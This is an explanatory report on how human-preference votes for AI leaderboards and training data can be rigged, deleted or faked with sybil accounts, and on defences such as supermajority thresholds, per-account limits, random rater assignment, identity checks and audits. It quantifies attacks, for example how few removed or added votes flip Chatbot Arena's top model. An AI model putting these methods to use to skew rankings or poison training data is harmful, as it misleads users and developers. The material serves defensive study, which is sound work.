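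In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues used this effect in simulations with about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. They treated 90% of the votes as already cast and used the rest as votes from honest users during the attack. The models are anonymous, so an attacker has to recognise them from their answers. Min and colleagues trained a program to do this, but first assumed that the attacker always knows which models are competing.

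Under that assumption, an attacker cast 20,000 votes, equal to about 1.3% of those already cast. Rigging only the votes that involved the favoured model raised it by about four places on average, and rigging every vote raised it by about ten. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes during the attack lowered the favoured model by only about one place. Min and colleagues also report that a few hundred rigged votes can improve a model's rank.

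A more realistic test used 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, and the attacker had to guess which models had written the answers. The favoured model rose about five places on average if the attacker had the past votes, and about three if the attacker knew only the published scores. In the larger simulation, discarding votes that contradicted the existing ranking reduced the gain, but the favoured model still rose six or seven places with the strictest filter.

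Fleisig and colleagues ran similar simulations in 2026 on about 100,000 votes and 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 votes raised some models by as many as 20 places. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move, and models near the top were harder to move.

They also raised models' ranks without dishonest votes, by adding real comparisons from areas where the favoured model does well. Reka Core, for example, rose from 33rd to 18th when they added comparisons with Hungarian prompts. Adding as few as 500 comparisons changed some ranks. An attacker could do this with several accounts and judge every answer sincerely, so a check for insincere votes would find nothing.

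Neither team tried to rig the live website, so the simulations don't show how many of these votes the site's checks would have caught. LMArena's text ranking now has more than 5 million votes, and Fleisig and colleagues expect an attacker would need correspondingly more votes to change it.

### Removing votes from a leaderboard

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, avoid trying every possible set of votes by estimating the influence of each vote:

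1. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes, and choose the leading model and a close rival.
2. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between the two scores would shrink without it. The estimate comes from the slope of the gap as that vote's weight changes, so it requires no new fit.
3. Remove the votes with the largest estimated effect, up to a chosen limit.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes, and check whether the rival is now ahead.

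The method takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. Step 4 is exact, so every change the method finds is real. The method can miss changes because its estimates ignore how removing one vote affects the influence of the others. An attacker who uses it gets a workable plan, but without a guarantee of an exact answer to the deletion problem.

The table shows how many votes Huang and colleagues had to remove to change the top model:

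| Votes | Total | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena, questions about images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena, web design | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, models with web search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

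In the two Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to the models in 43rd and 45th place. The Bradley-Terry model assigns such upsets a very low probability, so they have a large effect on the scores. Removing the two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview. These are two versions of the same model with almost equal scores, so a user who relied on the ranking would have lost little by choosing the wrong one.

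MT-bench's rankings are much more robust than those from this Chatbot Arena dataset. Huang and colleagues credit its 80 carefully written questions and expert raters. MT-bench also compares only six models, so it has about 220 human votes for each pair, while the Chatbot Arena dataset has about 30. Huang and colleagues found no clear difference in robustness between rankings from human and AI judges.

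*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compares the effects of removing, adding and reversing votes. On the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, they changed which model ranked first by removing five votes, adding nine or reversing three. For WebDev Arena, they needed to remove 179 votes, whereas Huang and colleagues needed to remove 18. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest set of votes that works, so the minimum may be below 18.

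Oyarhoseini and colleagues also report that adding votes equal to 5% of the total could not change the results on Vision Arena, WebDev Arena or MT-bench. It is doubtful that this holds if an attacker can choose the outcomes of the added votes. Reversing 25 votes was enough to change the result on Vision Arena, and reversing a vote in a close contest has about the same effect as adding two votes for the other side. Adding about 50 well-chosen votes should therefore change the result too, far fewer than the roughly 1,500 they allowed. Their search may not have considered adding the same vote many times.

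Up to 30 random vote changes hardly affected the Chatbot Arena ranking, whereas the same number of deliberately chosen changes clearly did. Careless raters therefore do much less damage per vote than attackers, but there can be many more of them. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with coin tosses moved two models by up to five places.

Overturning a ranking takes more changes if the lower-ranked model must end up clearly ahead, with confidence intervals that no longer overlap. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that this took about 13 times as many changes on average as merely swapping the order of the two scores.

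### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm in the PluriHarms dataset. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes this dataset, in which 100 people recruited on Prolific each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They did this with all the raters, then with each half separately.

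The 18.6% figure in the paper's abstract probably combines two smaller figures from the appendix. Compared with using all the raters, using only the consistent half reversed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half reversed it for 11 (7.3%). Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore reversed about 11% of the verdicts, and this meant removing half the raters rather than a few.

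Most raters who judged consistently were also stricter. The consistent half's harm ratings were on average about 13 points higher than the other half's, so removing the inconsistent raters makes the remaining group more likely to call a prompt harmful. A company could shift its model's standards this way while believing it was only improving its data.

It isn't clear that the removed raters were worse. Ghafouri and colleagues call raters inconsistent if their scores for prompts about the same kind of harm vary a lot compared with how much their scores vary overall. But Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives a mild question about self-harm a 20 and a dangerous one a 90 may look inconsistent, while a rater who gives both a 90 looks consistent and strict. That could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues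 say it's still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

### Has anyone tested a Condorcet rule?

No published experiment appears to have tested Schulze's method or ranked pairs on preference data with fake or missing raters. Ghafouri and colleagues come close with a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful". Every Condorcet rule is a majority vote when there are only two options, so their result shows how missing raters can affect the outcome under any of these rules, but it doesn't cover choices among three or more options.

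Other recent work uses Condorcet rules for different purposes. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes Schulze's method and ranked pairs among many ways to rank AI models. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) designs and mathematically analyses training methods that approximate two Condorcet rules, Copeland's and Kemeny's. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who know how a developer combines judgements can influence the result through their labels and the comparisons they choose to provide.

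The closest test with more than two candidates concerns benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for measuring what AI models can do. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat each task as a voter who ranks the models by their scores. A dishonest developer can train a model on some of the tasks, and they assume this puts the model first on each of those tasks. This corresponds to bribing voters, not adding or removing them.

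Researchers calculated how many of a benchmark's 24 tasks each of 4,507 models would need to reach first place. The median was 12 when head-to-head majorities decided the winner, and 22 when the average win rate against all other models did, as under Borda's rule. The head-to-head rule was therefore much easier to rig.

A model that comes first on 12 of 24 tasks can't lose to any rival head to head, because a rival can be ahead of it on at most the other 12. But if its results on those 12 are mediocre, a strong rival that is near the top on all 24 may match or beat its average rank. This advantage of Borda's rule depends on having many candidates and disappears when raters compare only two answers.

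Gordienko and colleagues also prove that choosing the tasks is NP-hard under Borda's rule, but they could still calculate how many tasks each model needed on this real benchmark.

### What would carry over to a vote on each prompt

The attack by Hillel and colleagues could still work if ordinary users wrote the prompts, even if the collector asked several raters to rank the same answers to each prompt, applied Schulze's method, and trained a model on the winners. The attacker would be the only person rating the answers to their own prompts, and every Condorcet rule elects a single voter's first choice. The rule could help only if other people also judged those answers.

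Adding votes between two answers other than the winner would be less useful for changing the result under a Condorcet rule than under the Bradley-Terry model. If one answer beats all the others head to head, only votes that reduce its own margins can make it lose. The two votes whose removal changed first place on Chatbot Arena were defeats by weak models. Under a Condorcet rule, removing them would not have changed first place if GPT-4-0125-preview had beaten every other model head to head. When there is a majority cycle, votes between two other answers can still matter, because they change the strength of paths.

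A Condorcet rule gives no such advantage when an attacker adds or removes votes in the direct contest. In the example with A, B and C, adding 11 votes for B over A puts B first under the Bradley-Terry model and under every Condorcet rule, and so does removing 11 of the votes for A over B. The finding that the required number of votes grows with the total should also apply to Condorcet rules. If 55% of the raters prefer A to B, A's margin is 10 votes among 100 raters and 1,000 among 10,000.

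If each prompt were decided by a separate election, each election would usually have far fewer raters than a leaderboard has votes. An attacker would therefore need very few votes to change the result for one prompt, but would have to repeat this on many prompts to change much of the training data. Training on a changed result for one prompt could still affect the model's responses to other prompts.

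A separate vote on each prompt also wouldn't stop someone from choosing which prompts are put to a vote. If an attacker submitted 500 Hungarian prompts and a fair vote picked the best answer to each, the training data would still contain 500 extra examples in Hungarian. If one model had written most of the winning answers, the trained model would learn more from that model's answers than it otherwise would.

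## What can protect the result if computational hardness does not?

A collector can require a larger majority before changing anything, limit what each account can do, assign raters at random, check who the raters are, and audit the result. These measures work only if fake accounts are rare, expensive or detectable, and each one costs money, reduces privacy or loses information.

### Keeping the current answer unless the majority is large

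Shahaf and colleagues assume that some fake accounts will always get through. Their rules protect the status quo, so that fake accounts can't replace it against the wishes of most real voters. In preference data, the status quo could be the current model's answer to a prompt.

Let s be the largest share of all votes that may be fake. In the worst case, every fake vote supports a change. If half of the real voters support it too, it gets s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2 of all votes. A change that gets more than this must have a majority among the real voters.

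The fake votes could also all oppose the change. The real voters, who make up 1 − s of the total, must then supply more than (1 + s)/2, which is possible only if s is below one third. If s is one third or more, fake accounts can block every change, but they still can't force one.

If s is 0.2, the threshold is 60%. Out of 1,000 votes, 200 may be fake, and a change needs more than 600 votes. If all the fake votes are for the change, it still needs more than 400 of the 800 real votes. If they are all against it, it needs more than 600 of the 800, or 75%.

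| Share of fake votes | A change needs more than | Support needed among real voters if all fake votes oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% of all votes | 55.3% |
| 10% | 55% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 92.9% |
| One third | 66.7% | impossible |

The collector has to estimate s. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of accounts and adding a safety margin. If 10 of 100 sampled accounts are fake, the true share could plausibly be 16%, so the threshold should be 58% rather than 55%. If the check misses rented accounts, the estimate will be too low.

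The method also needs a default. In *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue that the status quo should be an option in every vote, because an organiser who offers only new proposals has in effect vetoed it. When raters compare two new answers, the collector could by default leave the pair out of the training data unless one answer passes the threshold.

When there are several new answers, Shahaf and colleagues first shortlist those that beat the current answer by the larger majority. They then elect any answer that beats all the others on the shortlist by the same majority. Their proof overlooks a gap in this rule. Suppose the threshold is 60% and r is the current answer. 50 real voters rank x > y > r, 30 real voters rank r > x > y, and 20 fake accounts rank y > r > x. Only y makes the shortlist, because it beats r by 70 votes to 30, while x ties with r at 50 each.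 So y wins, although every real voter prefers x to y. Requiring the winner to beat every other answer by more than 60%, including those not on the shortlist, closes the gap and would keep r in this example.

For numerical settings, such as how strict a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, Shahaf and colleagues trim the votes. If the median vote is above the current value and s is 0.2, the collector discards the highest 20% of votes and takes the median of the rest. If this new median is still above the current value, it becomes the new setting. Otherwise, the setting stays the same.

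### When honest raters stay away

The thresholds above assume that every real voter votes. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Suppose 10 of 100 accounts are fake and all of them vote, while 20 of the 90 real people abstain. If the abstainers might all oppose the change, the collector must count them as votes against it. The change then needs more than 55 of the 80 votes cast, or 69%. If the abstainers are a random selection of the real people, more than 45 votes are enough, because more than 35 of those must come from real people, a majority of the 70 who voted.

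Let s be the share of all accounts that are fake, and m the share that belong to real people who abstain. For real voters to be able to pass a change and fake accounts to be unable to force one, 3s + 2m must be below 1. If abstention is random, 3s + m must be below 1. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better. If 20% of accounts are fake, fewer than 20% may abstain under the first condition and fewer than 40% under the second. They give 20% fake and 20% abstaining as a combination that works, but 3s + 2m is then exactly 1. With 100 accounts, the 60 real people who vote would need more than 60 votes to pass a change.

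These limits are strict when raters choose their own prompts. Suppose each real rater judges a random tenth of the prompts, while every fake account judges the prompt the attacker is targeting. Then m is 0.9 × (1 − s), and the rule works only if fewer than 4.8% of all accounts are fake.

### Limiting what one account can change

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) considers raters who each score only a few of many items. An item may have no honest raters, in which case a single attacker can decide its median score. Schulze's method has the same weakness when only one person has voted.

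Their algorithm, Mehestan, guarantees that removing one account changes each item's final score by at most a chosen amount, L. An attacker with F accounts can therefore change a score by at most F × L. The main tool is a modified median. If the raters of an item gave it the scores θ₁, θ₂ and so on, its combined score is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − θ₁| + |z − θ₂| + …

Without the first term, the result would be the ordinary median. The first term keeps z near 0 unless enough raters support another value. If L is 0.1 and a single account gives an item a score of 10, the combined score is only 0.1. If 20 honest raters each give the item a score of 1 instead, the combined score is 1. Adding ten fake accounts that score the item −1 leaves the combined score at 1. With 15 fake accounts it falls to 0.5, and with 30 it falls to −1.

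Mehestan must also deal with raters who use the scale differently, since one rater's 6 may be another's 9:

1. It stretches or shrinks each rater's scores so that their lowest is 0 and their highest is 1.
2. It compares raters who scored the same items. If one rater's scores for two items are twice as far apart as another's, this suggests a correction to the scale. The algorithm combines all such suggestions for each rater with a robust average, which limits the effect of extreme values.
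3. It shifts each rater's scores up or down in the same way, so that the scores for shared items match as well as possible.
4. It combines the corrected scores for each item with the modified median.

Steps 2 to 4 each use a stricter limit, L/7, so that their combined effect stays within L.

For example, half the raters score the first three of four items −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score the last three 0, 4 and 6. Step 1 changes these scores to 0, 1/3 and 1 for the first group and 0, 2/3 and 1 for the second. Both groups now put the two shared items 2/3 apart, so step 2 changes nothing. Step 3 raises the second group's scores by 1/3, so both groups give the shared items the same scores.

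A smaller L reduces the influence of honest raters as well as attackers, so an item that few people have scored stays close to 0. Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers opinions shared by all raters if enough of them score each item. In the example with four items, their guarantee requires more than 1,280 raters per item at L = 0.1. It also requires every two raters to have scored at least two of the same items, which is rarely true of preference data.

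Mehestan can work with less data than its proof requires. In simulations with 150 raters and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 improved the results when there were attackers and made them only slightly worse when there were none. When raters scored very few items, a simple median of the rescaled scores did better than Mehestan.

The limit applies to each account, so a person with ten accounts has ten times as much influence. Mehestan can give accounts unequal voting rights, so a collector could give unverified accounts a tenth of a vote. The limit also applies to each item separately, so one account that scores 1,000 items can shift all of them slightly, and a reward model trained on the scores might learn the common pattern. A collector therefore needs to cap the number of judgements per account as well. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, an attacker supplied 200 hostile ratings, which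 would take ten accounts under a cap of 20.

### Assigning raters at random

If the collector decides at random who judges which prompt, an attacker can't send all the fake accounts to one prompt. The next table shows how often fake accounts hold a majority among a prompt's raters:

| Raters per prompt | 10% of the pool fake | 20% fake | 30% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 21.6% |
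| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.9% |

These figures assume that each place is filled independently and that every account is equally likely to get it. Both assumptions are nearly true if the pool is large and raters can't pick or skip prompts. The second fails if fake accounts work longer hours. If 10% of the accounts are fake and each does three times as much work as an honest one, they fill 25% of the places and hold a majority on 10.4% of prompts with five raters, compared with 0.9% if all accounts did equal work.

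Fake accounts can also change a result without being a majority. Suppose each honest rater has a 60% chance of preferring x to y. With five honest raters, y wins 32% of the time. If 10% of the pool is fake and always votes for y, this rises to 43%. Random assignment stops an attacker from choosing which comparisons to influence, but fake accounts can still affect the ones they are assigned.

If 20% of the pool is fake, requiring four of the five raters to agree reduces the share of prompts that fake accounts could decide alone from 5.8% to 0.7%. However, when honest raters split 60 to 40 on a prompt, five of them reach that level of agreement only 42% of the time, so the collector would pay for such comparisons and then discard more than half of them.

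Random assignment also limits the company's ability to skew the data. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the collector skewed the data by choosing which honest people judged which items. A company that draws the assignments from a public source of random numbers can't do this. But it also can't send medical questions to doctors unless it draws at random from a pool of doctors. That pool is smaller, so it is easier to fill with fake accounts. Random assignment doesn't work when chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts, though the company could send a sample of those answers to other raters.

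### Checking that each rater is a different person

To protect the result, someone has to verify raters' identities. According to *Identity Amortization* (2026), John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* showed that a system without a central authority generally can't stop one person from appearing as many. A company that collects preference data can be that authority, so it mainly has to decide how much checking it and its raters will accept.

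The mildest checks stop only mass registration. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, doesn't stop a person from opening several accounts by hand. A limit on accounts per internet address has to be generous because many people may share an address. Researchers have tried to design memory tests that a person can pass once but not twice, but the results haven't been reliable.

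Reputation can help, but only if it starts from people the collector already trusts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof that no reputation system that treats all accounts alike can resist sybils. It also cites an analysis which found that a community has to distrust newcomers if people can easily start again under a new name. An honest new rater would then count for little at first.

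Requiring identity documents makes extra accounts harder to create, but it puts honest people at risk. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, reports a breach allegedly traced to IDScan.net. Conitzer and Yokoo thought that demanding such information would doom most internet applications because users are unwilling to provide it. If people who care about privacy refuse to take part, the preference data will not include their views.

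A personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is a real person who doesn't already have one, without necessarily showing who they are. One proposal, the pseudonym party, hands out credentials at a physical gathering. World ID instead uses a device called the Orb, which photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are unique (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). A related tool, Privacy Pass, gives each user a limited number of anonymous tokens, so a collector could accept one judgement per token without knowing who made it.

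*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) stresses that these guarantees hold only if people can't resell or share the credentials and automated agents can't generate them. People already rent out Outlier accounts that have passed an ID check, and they could rent out credentials in the same way. An iris scan can prevent one person from getting ten credentials, but it can't stop that person from paying nine others for the use of theirs. Finding those nine people is still harder than buying nine phone numbers.

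### Making extra votes expensive

Wagman and Conitzer accept that people can vote more than once but assume that extra votes cost something. In their 2008 model there are two options and the first vote is free. Each further vote costs a fraction c of what winning is worth to the voter. They found the rule that follows the majority as closely as possible without ever making an extra vote worthwhile:

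- If all votes are for the same option, it wins.
- Otherwise, an option that leads by d votes wins with probability 1/2 + c × d, or with certainty once this reaches 1.

An extra vote costs c and raises an option's chance of winning by at most c. If c is 0.15, an option that leads 3 to 2 wins 65% of the time, and one that leads 4 to 1 wins 95% of the time. As the number of voters grows, very close results become rarer, so the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 1. If extra votes are free, a false-name-proof rule has to toss a coin whenever the voters aren't unanimous. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends the approach to arbitrary costs.

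The collector has to know how much winning is worth to the attacker. If an account costs $25 and winning is worth $1,000, c is 0.025, and the more popular option is certain to be elected if it leads by 20 votes. If winning is worth $1 million, the lead has to be 20,000. With a smaller lead, the rule would sometimes have to elect the less popular option to keep extra votes from paying off.

The rule also fails when supporters share the cost of extra votes. Wagman and Conitzer derived a second rule that avoids this failure, but its outcome depends only weakly on the votes. At c = 0.1, an option with 60% of the votes wins only about 54% of the time, however many people vote. A fee for extra accounts is hard to combine with paid rating work, because a second account earns its owner money.

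### Auditing the result

After the count, the collector can check whether any one rater decided the result by recomputing it without each rater in turn. This takes little time under Schulze's method. In the election of eight, removing any one of the six a > b > c or b > c > a voters breaks the tie between a and b, but removing either of the other two doesn't. The test is weak against fake accounts, because removing one of 81 may change nothing. The collector should therefore also recompute the result without each group of accounts that share a payment address, a device or a sign-up date.

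A more general measure is the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots that must change to alter the set of winners. It differs from the margin between two candidates. Reisch, Rothe and Schend prove in *The Margin of Victory in Schulze, Cup, and Copeland Elections* that deciding whether the margin of victory is at most k is NP-complete for Schulze's method. Deciding whether it is exactly k is DP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that require a yes to one NP question (are k changes enough?) and a no to another (are k − 1 enough?). The margin of victory is easy to compute for Borda's rule, plurality and approval voting. Hardness is therefore a disadvantage of Schulze's method here, because it makes the auditor's job harder.

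With three or four answers, the auditor can get round the computational hardness by using the same methods as an attacker. With more answers, a simple lower bound may be enough. Suppose a is the only winner, and a's strongest path to each rival is at least 200 stronger than the rival's strongest path back. Adding or removing a ballot can reduce this gap by at most 2, so it would take at least 100 additions or removals to end a's sole victory. Changing a ballot can reduce the gap by up to 4, so it would take at least 50 changes.

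Knowing the lead also tells an auditor how many accounts to check. Suppose x beats y by 600 votes to 400. If most real raters don't prefer x, at least 200 of the 600 votes for x must be fake, or one in three. If the auditor picks eight of these accounts at random and all are genuine, the chance of having missed that many fakes is below 5%. The number of checks rises quickly as the result gets closer:

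| Result | Fake votes needed | Accounts to check |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 400 | 200 of 600 | 8 |
| 540 to 460 | 80 of 540 | 19 |
| 505 to 495 | 10 of 505 | 130 |

This assumes that the check can detect duplicates. The auditor could ask all the chosen raters to join the same video call. A person with 200 accounts could still appear as one of those raters, so the auditor would catch them only if the sample included at least two of their accounts. In the first case, the auditor would need 13 raters instead of eight to be equally sure of this. Deepfakes could defeat such a call. World now sells a service for Zoom that is meant to show that participants are human.

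Checking some voters' identities can replace checking everyone's. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes looking at the votes first and then checking only whether certain groups of them came from different people. If x beats y by 540 votes to 460, for example, it is enough to confirm that 461 different people voted for x. The votes for y don't need checking, because duplicates among them would only make x's real lead larger.

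Auditors can also use statistics if they know roughly how many accounts people have. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) proposes a test for votes between two options in which each voter has a random number of identities. For example, if 1,000 people have one account each and vote by tossing a coin, the standard deviation of the lead is about 32 votes. If 5% of them have ten accounts each, it is about 77. A lead of 80 would be good evidence of a real majority in the first case but not in the second. If only one side uses extra accounts, knowing the standard deviation isn't enough.

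Checking for duplicate ballots works better across many prompts than on one, because honest raters often submit the same ranking for a single prompt. If two honest raters have a 70% chance of agreeing on each two-answer prompt, independently of the others, the chance that they agree on 100 in a row is about 3 in 10 quadrillion. Assigning prompts at random makes this comparison harder because two raters seldom see the same ones, so the collector would have to give everyone some prompts in common. An attacker can avoid detection by varying the fake accounts' answers on prompts that don't matter to the attack.

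None of these checks on existing accounts reveals votes that the company has removed. The company can publish its rules for removing raters before it collects any data, so that it can't choose a filter because it likes the outcome. It can then report the result with and without the removed raters. But attackers can also read the published rules and learn what to avoid, so the company could instead deposit them with an outside auditor and publish them after the count. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the rules in advance, which would let anyone check later that they hadn't changed.

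### What Schulze's method offers once raters are verified

Even verified raters can disagree, so a collector still has to combine their rankings. Maushagen and colleagues note that Schulze's method satisfies many natural, desirable axioms, which don't depend on computational hardness. The method elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and near-identical answers don't split the vote.

Suppose 40 of 100 verified raters prefer x and 60 prefer y. If the model also produces a near-copy of y, the 60 may split their first choices equally between the two versions. Under plurality, x then wins with 40 votes against 30 and 30. Under Schulze's method, one of the versions of y wins, because each beats x by 60 to 40.

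This benefit requires the collector to ask for rankings, which take raters longer than picking a favourite and don't show how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Verified raters can still rank answers insincerely, and with four or more answers, a rater who ranks honestly can occasionally get a worse result than by abstaining.

Simpler rules are easier to explain and audit. Shahaf and colleagues argue that voters' trust depends on understanding the rule, and that it is worth giving up other desirable properties for simplicity. Schulze's method is simple enough for public use. Menton and Singh list MTV and several branches of the Pirate Party among its users. But when raters compare only two answers, it gives the same result as a majority vote, which is easier to explain and lets anyone calculate the margin of victory from the totals.
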